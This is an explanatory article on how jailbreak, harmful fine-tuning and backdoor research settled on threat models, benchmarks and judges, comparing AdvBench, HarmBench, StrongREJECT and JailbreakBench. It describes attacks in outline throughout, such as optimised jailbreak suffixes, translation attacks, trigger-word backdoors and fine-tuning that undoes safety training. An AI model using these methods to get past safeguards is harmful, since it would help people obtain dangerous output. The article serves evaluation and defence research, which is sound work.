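# How AI safety subfields settle on shared threat models and benchmarks

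## What do a threat model and a benchmark fix?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. Some AI safety research studies how people get around that training and what might stop them. Jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and backdoors are three subfields of this research. All three began with scattered demonstrations that a safeguard could fail. Within a few years, each had a standard setting, meaning a default set of attacker assumptions, datasets, models and scores that researchers adopt without arguing for it. A standard setting consists mostly of a threat model and a benchmark.

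### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and researchers judge a defence against it. The idea comes from computer security. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set it out for machine learning at a time when other researchers were quickly breaking most newly published defences. They treat the threat model as part of the defence and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

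The attacker's goal varies by application. For example, the designer of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they know the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Limits on the attacker's capabilities include how far they may change an input and how many queries they may make.

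Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of defence is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot is "robust", and a critic then gets forbidden advice out of it after ten thousand automated attempts. The company can answer that it never had such a persistent attacker in mind, and it can give the same answer to the next critic, so no experiment ever counts against the claim. If "robust" instead means robust against every attacker, anyone able to edit the model's parameters can refute the claim at once, but the refutation provides no useful information.

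A stated threat model constrains both the defender and the critic. An attack that uses powers outside the stated limits does not break the defence, though it may be valuable research because it can show that the defence has little practical use. Within the limits, the critic should try as hard as possible, which means using an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Carlini and colleagues think that tests against older, unadapted attacks have very little value.

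Some later authors use "threat model" more broadly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) includes the benchmark dataset and the attack's technical settings, because small unreported differences in them can change results considerably. The concern is fair, but it seems better to keep the attacker and the test materials separate. A dataset can be a poor sample of what attackers want, and readers can notice this only if those goals are stated separately.

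### Three kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens the safety training of a released or hosted model, whether or not the user intends it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase.

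*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) separates backdoors, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks by when the attacker acts and whether the attack must stay hidden. A backdoor attacker acts during training, before release, and must hide the trigger from the defender. Harmful fine-tuning also works through training, but it happens after release and needs no concealment. Jailbreaks belong to a wider class of attacks that happen after release, while the model is in use, and change only the input.

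The point about concealment applies best when the attacker has downloaded the model and can do anything with the copy. The same paper describes an attacker who pays to fine-tune the model through a service the defender runs. The defender can inspect the training data in that case, so the attacker may well have something to hide.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls. In this taxonomy, jailbreaks require query access, removing safeguards by fine-tuning requires control over the model, and backdoors can come from control over some of the training data. The taxonomy also describes an attack that combines two of these categories, a backdoor that works as a universal jailbreak. The attacker plants a word during training, and anyone who later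 includes it in a prompt gets past the model's refusals.

Timing also determines what the defender can do. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter after it learns of a new jailbreak, but once it releases the parameters for download, any protection against fine-tuning must already be in the model. The attacker's budget therefore matters a lot in research on harmful fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes an attacker who cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, and its weaker standard of resistance requires only that harmful training take more steps than the attacker's budget allows. An attacker with an unlimited budget could train a harmful model from scratch, so protecting the released one would be pointless.

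Such limits are partly a matter of choice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast language models with image classifiers, where researchers could at least bound how much an attacker altered a picture. They see no comparable bound for jailbreaks, because harmful output is unwelcome whatever the input was. But if every input counts as a valid attack, so does asking a model to repeat a harmful passage, which produces harmful output without revealing a new weakness. Researchers therefore have to choose which inputs count, and if they choose differently from paper to paper, their results describe different attackers.

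### From a threat model to a score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the threat model for jailbreaks a formal shape. It is a triple (s, D, C):

- s is the success criterion. It takes a response, together with the harmful request behind it, and returns 1 if the response is undesirable behaviour in the sense of the study and 0 if it is not.
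- D is a probability distribution over harmful requests. It describes which goals are of interest and how much weight each of them has.
- C is the set of conditions, meaning the constraints, resources and information under which the attacker works.

In the older vocabulary, the attacker's goals have become s and D, while knowledge and capabilities have gone into C.

Experimenters can usually impose C, but they have no direct access to s or D. Chouldechova and colleagues call s an "oracle", and the nearest thing to it would be an expert ruling on each response under a written policy. D covers far more requests than anyone could test. Experimenters therefore substitute a finite prompt set for D and a judge for s. The judge is the person, rule or model used to decide whether an output counts as a successful attack.

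A hypothetical study illustrates the substitutions. A team wants to know how easily a chatbot helps with fraud. Its criterion s is that the reply contains help a fraudster could use. Its D is the range of requests that fraudsters bring to chatbots. Under its C, the attacker sends one message, sees only the reply and doesn't know the developer's standing instructions to the model. The team writes 100 requests, applies a new jailbreak method to each, sends the results to the chatbot and has a second language model label the replies. The second model labels 65 replies as successes with the new method and 40 with an older one.

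Chouldechova and colleagues use the same two rates in their own hypothetical to separate what such a team has observed from what it would like to conclude. The team can be sure that 65 is more than 40, but "the new method is better" is a claim about s and D. That claim depends on whether the 100 requests resemble those of real fraudsters and whether the labelling model would agree with the expert.

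The team would report its result as an attack success rate (ASR) of 65%. ASR is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met. The name is a little misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the denominator is usually the number of goals and not the number of attacks. An attacker may have several tries at each goal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version for n goals with up to K responses each:

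ASR = (number of goals for which the judge passes at least one of up to K responses) / n

Readers therefore need to know K to interpret the number. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99^K, which is about 60% for K = 90.

The judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models, using the same 50 requests each time. One attack, which relies on translation into less widely used languages, scored 96.0% when the judge was a keyword rule that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It scored 2.7% when the judge was a language model instructed to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the answer was. They then read one model's 50 final replies and found that in 31 of them it had only translated the request back into English.

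When two judges disagree, researchers need human labels to tell which one is wrong. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A keyword rule agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and the best language model agreed 90.7% of the time. The paper also defines jailbreaking a model as finding an input whose output the judge accepts as meeting the harmful goal. This definition makes the task precise, but it also means that the judge's errors affect what counts as a jailbreak.

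### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems or methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a community of researchers must adopt the dataset and metric as its shared framework. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) keeps this condition in an updated definition. A published prompt set therefore becomes a benchmark in this fuller sense only when other people use it. The practice of using shared benchmarks has roots in the mid-1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM promoted common tasks for measuring progress in fields such as speech recognition.

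A recent example shows each part of the triple with its substitute. In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released its first complete jailbreak benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions C: the attacker submits a single text prompt, sees the response, and has no access to the model's parameters or standing instructions.

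The prompt set has 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. The team started with about 12,000 existing prompts and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 systems. Within each category, it ranked these by how many systems had answered safely and took the top 75. Two reviewers then picked short, direct requests that suited rewriting as jailbreaks. This is a sensible way to find prompts on which an attack can make a measurable difference, but it does not sample what attackers ask for, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the set is not a random sample of each category.

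A written standard rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. The judge, an ensemble of language models, missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable responses in a human-labelled set.

Across eight models, the judge found unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbreak versions. The judge's error rates evidently do not carry over to these responses. If it had flagged 37.9% of acceptable replies and a larger share of bad ones, it would have rated at least 37.9% of the responses unsafe, whatever the models did. Maple and colleagues advise against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates. Their ASR is also a share of responses, while the usual ASR is a share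 of goals.

### What agreement offers a new subfield

When Chao and colleagues introduced JailbreakBench in 2024, they found no standard practice for testing jailbreaks. Papers computed costs and success rates in incompatible ways, and many withheld their prompts or relied on commercial models that kept changing. Agreeing on a threat model, a prompt set and a judge can address the incompatible measurements by putting different methods' scores on the same scale, though a shared test alone does not make every comparison sound.

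A shared threat model and benchmark also make results easier to reproduce. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates in the papers from which they took their attacks. One reason they give is that studies had defined "success" differently: as the model not openly refusing, making a real attempt to answer, or doing what the request asked. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that published code is often not enough. Two papers may use the same model, dataset and attack but differ in software details such as formatting or compression, in which case readers cannot tell whether a gain came from the new method. They want reviewers to discourage attacks that lack an open implementation or a place in an established framework.

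A shared benchmark also makes it easier to enter the field. A doctoral student with an idea for a defence does not have to write a hundred harmful requests, recruit experts to label the answers and rebuild every earlier attack. Chao and colleagues designed their tests to run entirely on cloud-based models so that groups without specialised hardware could take part. Schwinn and colleagues mention that with narrow, simple datasets, fewer researchers have to spend time with a wide range of toxic material.

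Researchers may neglect whatever the agreed setting omits. Schwinn and colleagues, who want simpler and more uniform tests, concede that such tests may lead researchers to overlook problems that arise only in complete systems, where the model is combined with filters and monitoring.

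## How did jailbreak research settle on its test prompts and scores?

The standard test setup for jailbreak research came mainly from four benchmarks released between July 2023 and the spring of 2024: AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. Each team thought the existing tests were inadequate, and the last three benchmarks borrowed from earlier material.

### AdvBench

In early 2023, most published jailbreaks were written by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request. Existing adversarial benchmarks for language models tested whether an attacker could fool a model on a specific task, such as judging the sentiment of a text. The team needed to test whether a model would produce harmful content,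 so it built its own benchmark, AdvBench.

AdvBench has two parts. The first is a list of 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly. The second is a list of harmful behaviours, written as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model's reply attempts the task. The paper reports 500 behaviours, while later papers report 520. To make the behaviours, the team wrote 50 examples by hand, then showed five at a time to a model without safety training and asked it for ten more each time.

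Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid a debate about what a model should refuse, so they relied on the fact that most models already refused the kinds of requests on their list. They expected to revise the list if developers' prohibitions changed.

The AdvBench paper defines success as a "reasonable attempt" at the behaviour and allows for human judgement. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and Chao and colleagues both report that, in practice, AdvBench became associated with phrase matching, an easier method that checks only for stock refusals.

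For the first results, the team optimised one suffix on 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models. The best earlier method succeeded on 98% and 35%. Suffixes made on open models also worked on commercial ones. In a test of 388 behaviours, at least one of several suffixes succeeded on 86.6% with GPT-3.5, 66.0% with Google's PaLM-2, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. The PaLM-2 figure is not fully comparable with the others, because the team checked eight replies from that model and counted a success if any of them complied.

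GCG became the standard baseline for new attacks, which probably helped spread AdvBench. HarmBench surveys ten papers on automated attacks. Besides the original GCG paper, five of them compared their methods with GCG, and three of those five also used AdvBench's behaviours or a subset of 50.

### HarmBench

Although these papers shared some prompts, they did not use a common test. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the ten papers. Two papers used the 50-behaviour subset with GPT-4 as the judge, and another used all of AdvBench with both phrase matching and a different GPT judge. Others used their own lists of 40 to 390 behaviours.

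They also found that nobody had standardised the length at which experimenters cut off the model's reply. Changing this length could change the ASR by up to 30% under phrase matching, presumably because a refusal phrase may come late in the reply. AdvBench was also narrow, with only 58 distinct behaviours after the team merged the near-duplicates.

HarmBench, released in February 2024, has 510 behaviours. The team had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote behaviours by hand with the summary as a guide. They fall into four groups:

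- 200 standard behaviours are short requests modelled on AdvBench and on the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition.
- 100 copyright behaviours ask for protected text, such as song lyrics.
- 100 contextual behaviours come with a passage of background material that the request refers to.
- 110 multimodal behaviours come with an image.

The contextual group addresses a weakness of the older lists, which include requests that a search engine can already answer. A model that answers these adds little harm. One author spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 AdvBench behaviours and found answers to half. The same effort on 20 of the contextual behaviours found none. The team also removed requests that many people would make for legitimate reasons, such as requests for encryption code.

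The team trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, to judge replies by imitating GPT-4's verdicts. This judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for AdvBench's phrase matching. The team fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and reserved 410 behaviours for final testing. It also supplied a separate judge for development, because some earlier papers had optimised their attacks against the same judge that later scored them.

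Mazeika and colleagues then compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. For example, the AutoDAN attack succeeded on 75.0% of the text behaviours with the open model Zephyr 7B, but on 0.5% with Llama 2 7B Chat. The team had also trained a version of Zephyr to resist GCG. GCG's success rate on this model was only 5.5%, but an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request reached 60.8%. Testing the defence against GCG alone would have made it look far stronger.

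The comparison also contradicted an earlier suggestion that larger models are harder to attack. Size made no consistent difference within any of six model families, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The comparison deliberately concentrates on defences inside the model and mostly leaves out external filters, because a fair test of a filter needs an adaptive attack. This reason is sound, but it means that the leading comparison of 2024 provided little evidence about complete products. The Claude and Gemini models were partial exceptions, since their filters could not be turned off.

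### StrongREJECT

In the same month, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, released a benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They raised a different problem, arguing that many reported successes were worthless to an attacker. One earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and illustrated it with a reply cut off after a few lines. When Souly and colleagues generated full replies to the same request, none contained usable information.

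Their test set has 313 requests in six categories that five companies' policies all prohibit. The team wrote or generated 221 of them and selected the rest from older sets, after removing near-duplicates, vague questions and requests that leading models would answer anyway. Each request had to have a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. This makes replies easier to grade and safer to publish. The HarmBench team wanted nearly the opposite for its contextual behaviours, which were meant to be requests that a search would not help with.

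The main novelty is the score. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reply does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 2 for persuasiveness. These rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5. Phrase matching would count the same reply as a complete success.

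To check the score, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to prompts that used 17 jailbreak methods, and took the median rating for each reply. On the scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. The new score and HarmBench's judge were each off by 0.01.

Souly and colleagues then ran 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. Most scored well below the scores reported in the papers that introduced them. The models were still far from safe, because an attacker who tried every method and kept the best reply to each request would average at least 0.95 on each model.

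Their explanation is that many jailbreaks damage the model's ability to answer. To separate ability from willingness, they applied the same 37 methods to Dolphin, a model whose safety training had been removed. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so a lower score had to come from poorer answers. They also applied the methods to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that best overcame refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most.

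HarmBench, by contrast, can count a reply with broken malicious code as a success, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. Both choices are defensible. A developer checking safety training would want to know whether the model tried to comply, whereas someone estimating the danger to the public would care whether the code runs. Both scores are often called jailbreak success, even though they measure different things.

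### JailbreakBench

Chao and colleagues released JailbreakBench a few weeks later. They objected to the practice of withholding prompts and to the lack of a benchmark well suited to adaptive attacks. HarmBench's fixed attack implementations make comparison easier but are less suited to testing defences that need a tailored attack. JailbreakBench therefore standardises the models, settings and judge, and lets researchers submit any attack.

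For each attack submitted to JailbreakBench, the repository stores the prompts, the replies, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries used. This keeps the prompts from being lost, which was a practical concern because a public website that collected hand-written jailbreaks had already gone offline. The first version of the JailbreakBench paper said that HarmBench had released no jailbreak prompts, and a later version corrected this.

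The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so that a defence cannot do well by refusing everything. The website flags any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. The judge is Llama-3-70B, which agreed with human experts about as often as GPT-4 did and, unlike GPT-4, could not be changed without notice. Submitters may not use the judge while developing an attack.

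The paper's threat model is advertised as clearly defined, but it is loose enough to cover several kinds of attacker. Submitters label each attack as white-box, black-box or transferred from another model, so readers can compare attacks of the same kind. Submitters may use prompts of any length, but they may not change the developer's standing instructions or write the beginning of the model's reply.

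In the first results, an attack combining a hand-made template with random search succeeded on 90% of behaviours with Llama-2 and 78% with GPT-4, compared with 3% and 4% for GCG. Although the benchmark was designed for adaptive attacks, Chao and colleagues first tested defences with non-adaptive ones, replaying prompts made for the undefended models. They acknowledge that this is probably the simplest kind of test.

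GCG's scores on one model varied widely between benchmarks. Using a separate suffix for each behaviour against Llama-2-7B-Chat, it scored 56% on AdvBench, 32.5% on HarmBench's text behaviours and 3% on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute most of the drop from earlier figures to harder behaviours and a more conservative judge. Other settings also changed, including the limit on reply length. JailbreakBench stops replies at 150 tokens by default, although the HarmBench team had chosen 512 because length had distorted earlier results.

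Scores on a small test set also depend more on chance. Souly and colleagues calculate that with 313 requests, the margin of error on an average score is at most 1.64 × √(0.25/313), or about 0.05, at 90% confidence. The same formula gives 0.08, or eight points, for the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, so a lead of three or four points on that benchmark is weak evidence by itself.

### How early choices of harm persisted

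The four sets share material as well as a purpose.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Origin | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500, or 520 in later counts | 50 hand-written examples, extended by a model | An attempt at the task; in practice, no refusal phrase |
| HarmBench | 510 | Written by the team; 200 modelled on AdvBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge | A clear attempt; for copyright, the protected text itself |
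| StrongREJECT | 313 | 221 new, 25 from AdvBench, 67 from other sources | A grade for specific, convincing help |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 55 new, 18 from AdvBench, 27 from the Trojan Detection Challenge and HarmBench | Harmful, specific content that addresses the request |

Almost half of JailbreakBench therefore comes from earlier lists. The projects also share researchers. Zou and Wang worked on both AdvBench and HarmBench, and Mazeika led both HarmBench and the competition that contributed to it.

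The behaviours taken from AdvBench may be easier to jailbreak than the new ones. On Vicuna, the random-search attack succeeded on all 18 behaviours from AdvBench and 82% of the new ones. Another attack, PAIR, succeeded on 83% of the AdvBench behaviours and 58% of the new ones. Chao and colleagues consider the rates fairly consistent across sources and think the differences probably reflect the mix of categories. It is hard to be sure with only 18 behaviours from AdvBench.

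The clearest continuity between jailbreak benchmarks is how they decide what counts as harm. AdvBench started from things that models already refused. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench started from companies' usage policies. StrongREJECT then discarded requests that current models would answer, including whole categories such as political lobbying and the unauthorised practice of law. This makes sense for a jailbreak test, because nobody needs a jailbreak to get an answer the model already gives. But it means a harm enters the test only after developers have decided to prevent it.

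Souly and colleagues warn that their test requests could become outdated as AI companies change their policies. They mention that OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses.

### What the default test assumes

By mid-2024, a jailbreak experiment usually consisted of one harmful request and one text reply, both in English, and the attack succeeded if the model complied. The four papers support this description, though each part needs some qualification.

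The most consistent feature of these benchmarks is that each test case is a single request. Souly and colleagues objected to an earlier collection of 38,961 conversations between testers and a model because it contained whole conversations instead of individual questions. An attacker may still send many queries while searching for a prompt. For example, PAIR used 88 on average with Llama-2 on JailbreakBench. But the judge is given only the request and a reply, so the benchmarks don't measure harm that builds up over a long conversation. HarmBench's contextual behaviours add background material but still fit into one prompt.

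AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench use text for both prompts and responses. HarmBench includes some behaviours with multimodal inputs, but its outputs are still text. None of the four measures what a model might do with access to software or a bank account.

HarmBench makes the assumption about English explicit. Its criteria require a reply to be in English or to be something an English speaker could easily recognise as a success, such as working code. StrongREJECT includes attacks that translate requests into other languages, but the requests were originally written in English.

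The generalisation that these benchmarks test for compliance is the weakest of the four. It fits AdvBench's behaviours and most of HarmBench, but not HarmBench's copyright behaviours, where the model must produce the protected text, or AdvBench's list of strings, where it must produce an exact sentence. StrongREJECT grades how useful a reply is. JailbreakBench's judge falls between compliance and usefulness, because a reply must contain specific harmful details and "Sure" alone is not enough.

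### Use in 2026

Researchers adopted these sets quickly. Two months after releasing a preliminary version of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues listed papers that had already used its behaviours, stored attacks or judge's instructions. Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the users.

Researchers were still using these sets in 2026. In January, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) tested a safety training method on AdvBench and StrongREJECT. In May, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) called HarmBench and AdvBench "two standard benchmarks" without further argument. The same month, *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HarmBench's contextual behaviours to diffusion language models, which refine many parts of a text at once instead of writing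 it word by word. These papers don't show what share of the field uses the old sets, but they do show that the sets have stayed in use longer than the models they were built to test.

Researchers now sometimes use these prompt sets for different purposes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) uses AdvBench to measure how often a model complies with plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak. It then combines JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours with 16 jailbreak templates to make 1,600 test cases.

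In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompts sampled from AdvBench to find the parameters that matter most to a model's safety. Adding random noise to the top 1% of these parameters in Llama3-8B raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%. They chose HarmBench and the newer WildJailbreak to show that the result held beyond AdvBench. HarmBench's standard behaviours follow AdvBench's pattern, so the HarmBench result is weaker evidence of this than it appears. The similar rise on WildJailbreak, from 30.5% to 67.5%, supports their claim.

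Papers that name the same benchmark may also use different sets of prompts. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses a version of HarmBench with 300 items. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) uses 191, the 200 standard behaviours minus the nine that also appear in JailbreakBench. It also uses 288 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, leaving out those that came from AdvBench. These careful exclusions were needed only because the benchmarks share prompts.

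Researchers have kept the prompts more consistently than the scoring methods that came with them. *SAFETYEDIT* replaces HarmBench's judge with one set of judges for all its data, though it keeps StrongREJECT's scoring rubric and applies it to the other prompt sets too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* replaces StrongREJECT's grader with its own to compare results across benchmarks. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim et al., 2026) tests a safety method on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, using GPT-4o to judge whether each reply refuses the request, whether it offers an alternative, and whether that alternative is unsafe. It uses these judgments rather than attack success rate as its main measure.

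## How did research on harmful fine-tuning get its standard setting?

Research on harmful fine-tuning grew quickly from the autumn of 2023, when several teams independently found that a little extra training could undo a model's safety training. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) dates the first five papers to between 4 October and 9 November. This survey, which its authors have updated into 2026, also describes in detail how researchers run their experiments.

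According to the survey, one of the five papers showed that 100 malicious examples were enough to undo safety training. Another found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. The remaining three showed that the effect did not depend on one type of training, that customers could produce it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that it could be produced with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

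Three of the five teams took their harmful requests from jailbreak research, two from AdvBench and one from the Trojan Detection Challenge. The other two teams wrote their own.

Huang and colleagues say that none of these early papers explicitly set out a threat model. Later work produced two, which differ mainly in how much the attacker controls.

### A customer and a downloader

One possible attacker is a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service. Customers of companies such as OpenAI can upload examples, and the company trains a copy of its model on them and runs the result on its own servers. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the customer controls only the uploaded data. The company chooses the training method and settings, may filter or change the data, and runs the finished model. The customer may be malicious or may have failed to check the data, which Huang and colleagues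 think is more common.

They suggest an unusual motive for the malicious customer, which is to get the company into legal trouble by making its servers produce harmful text. A more obvious motive would be to get help from a hosted model that is better than any the attacker could download.

The other possible attacker has downloaded the model's parameters, or weights, and controls everything that happens to the copy. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* focuses mainly on this attacker. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules and filters cannot restrain people who run their own copy.

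| | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls | The uploaded data | The weights, data, training and deployment |
| The defender controls | Safety training, fine-tuning, data filters and deployment | Safety training before release |
| The defender can act | Before, during and after fine-tuning | Only before release |

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists four conditions for a good defence:

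- Resistance: harmful training fails, or costs more than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: the protected model does ordinary tasks about as well as the unprotected one.
- Generalisation: the protection works against harmful data that the defender has never seen.
- Trainability: the model still learns harmless tasks at about the normal speed.

Trainability is optional, because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected.

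Huang and colleagues borrow resistance and stability for the hosted setting, but they redefine stability to mean that a customer's model must do its new task about as well as it would have without the defence. This is closer to trainability, and a fine-tuning company can hardly treat it as optional because customers are paying for that performance.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that the open-weights setting makes much sense. They ask why people would attack their own model, and why the developer should worry when it is not clearly responsible for what a user's copy produces. They also think defence looks very hard because the user can train for longer. That difficulty is real, but the motive is fairly easy to explain. Someone who wants help with phishing, the example in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, would remove the safeguards to get it, and the victims would suffer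 the same loss whoever was legally responsible.

### The hosted experiment

The survey's own experiments show what a typical test in the hosted setting involves:

1. Align the model. The researchers start with Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, in the version without safety training. They teach it to refuse with 1,000 harmful questions and safe answers from BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset that pairs harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers.
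2. Mix the customer's data. They build a set of 1,000 examples. A share p consists of harmful questions with harmful answers, also from BeaverTails. The rest comes from a benign task, typically SST2, in which the model labels the sentiment of a text.
3. Fine-tune the aligned model on the mixture, usually with LoRA.
4. Measure the harmful score and the fine-tune accuracy. The first shows how much safety the model has lost, and the second how well it does the benign task.

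A typical value of p is 0.1, which here means 100 harmful examples and 900 sentiment examples. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, so the same design covers the careful customer too. The harmful score is a simple share:

harmful score = (answers that the judge flags as harmful) / (harmful test questions)

Suppose the judge flags 300 answers to 1,000 new harmful questions, and the model labels 940 of 1,000 new sentences correctly. The harmful score is 30% and the fine-tune accuracy is 94%. A good defence would reduce the harmful score without reducing the fine-tune accuracy.

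Huang and colleagues give practical reasons for most of these choices. They start from a model without safety training so that they can align it themselves and track how much of the alignment survives. They also argue that a model already aligned by its developer may contain unknown ingredients, whose effect could be credited to a new defence. They use BeaverTails because it has good pairs of harmful questions and safe answers, SST2 because it is public and resembles something a customer might want, and LoRA because it is cheap enough for a company that serves many customers. They give no reason for setting p = 0.1.

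In these results, training on SST2 alone has little effect on the harmful score, but the score rises as p increases. The fine-tune accuracy hardly changes, so a customer who checked only the sentiment task would not notice that anything had gone wrong.

That last result depends partly on the design. Huang and colleagues chose a low learning rate, which keeps each training step's change to the parameters small, partly because fine-tuning at this rate did not raise the harmful score much. This is a sensible choice for a company, but it makes harmless data look safer than it did in the 2023 paper that first warned about such data.

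A second weakness is that the experiment relies heavily on BeaverTails. It supplies the safe answers for alignment, the harmful answers for the attack and, in the survey's experiments, the moderation model used as the judge. Some defences also train on harmful examples from the same source. Huang and colleagues insist that the attack, the defence and the test use different examples, which prevents the most obvious form of cheating, but examples from one dataset still resemble each other. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends a harder test, in which the defender trains without examples from one topic, such as animal abuse, and the attacker uses only that topic.

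Researchers have agreed less on how to judge whether answers are harmful. Some use a moderation model and report the share of flagged answers, others ask GPT-4 to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, and at least one team matches phrases. They also use different names for the result, including "harmfulness score" and "attack success rate". In an appendix of personal opinions, Huang and colleagues weigh the options for newcomers without recommending one. They write that GPT-4 is accurate and that the field accepts it, so "it has less chance to be questioned in the peer-review process", but that many groups may not be able to afford it.

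The remark about peer review is unusually direct evidence of how a default spreads. A researcher has a reason to use the accepted judge even if another would suit the study better, because reviewers are less likely to object to it.

### How much agreement was there?

Counts from the survey's tables give only a rough idea of how common this setting is, because the tables are selective.

BeaverTails is the most common source of harmful data, but only 16 of the 38 listed defences use it. Tiansheng Huang, the survey's first author, co-wrote nine of those 16 papers. Of the other 29 defences, only seven use BeaverTails. Only two of the survey's 23 attacks use it, so its use is mainly confined to research on defences.

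The group's influence may be growing. Seven of the listed defences date from 2025 or later, and six of them use BeaverTails. Huang co-authored four of those six. This could mean that the field is converging, or only that the survey's authors know their own recent work best.

The 38 defences have no standard starting model. Seventeen, including all nine of Huang's, start from a model without safety training, and 20 start from one that already has it. The table does not specify the type for the remaining one. The training method is more uniform, with 30 defences using LoRA in at least some experiments.

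Papers agree most closely on the attack. A separate table shows which attacks 31 defence papers tested, and 28 of those papers tested only ordinary fine-tuning on harmful or harmless data. But by a count of the table's entries, ten of the 28 used only harmless data, ten used only harmful data, and eight used both. This difference matters because a defence that preserves safety when a customer trains on maths problems may do nothing against a customer who uploads dangerous instructions.

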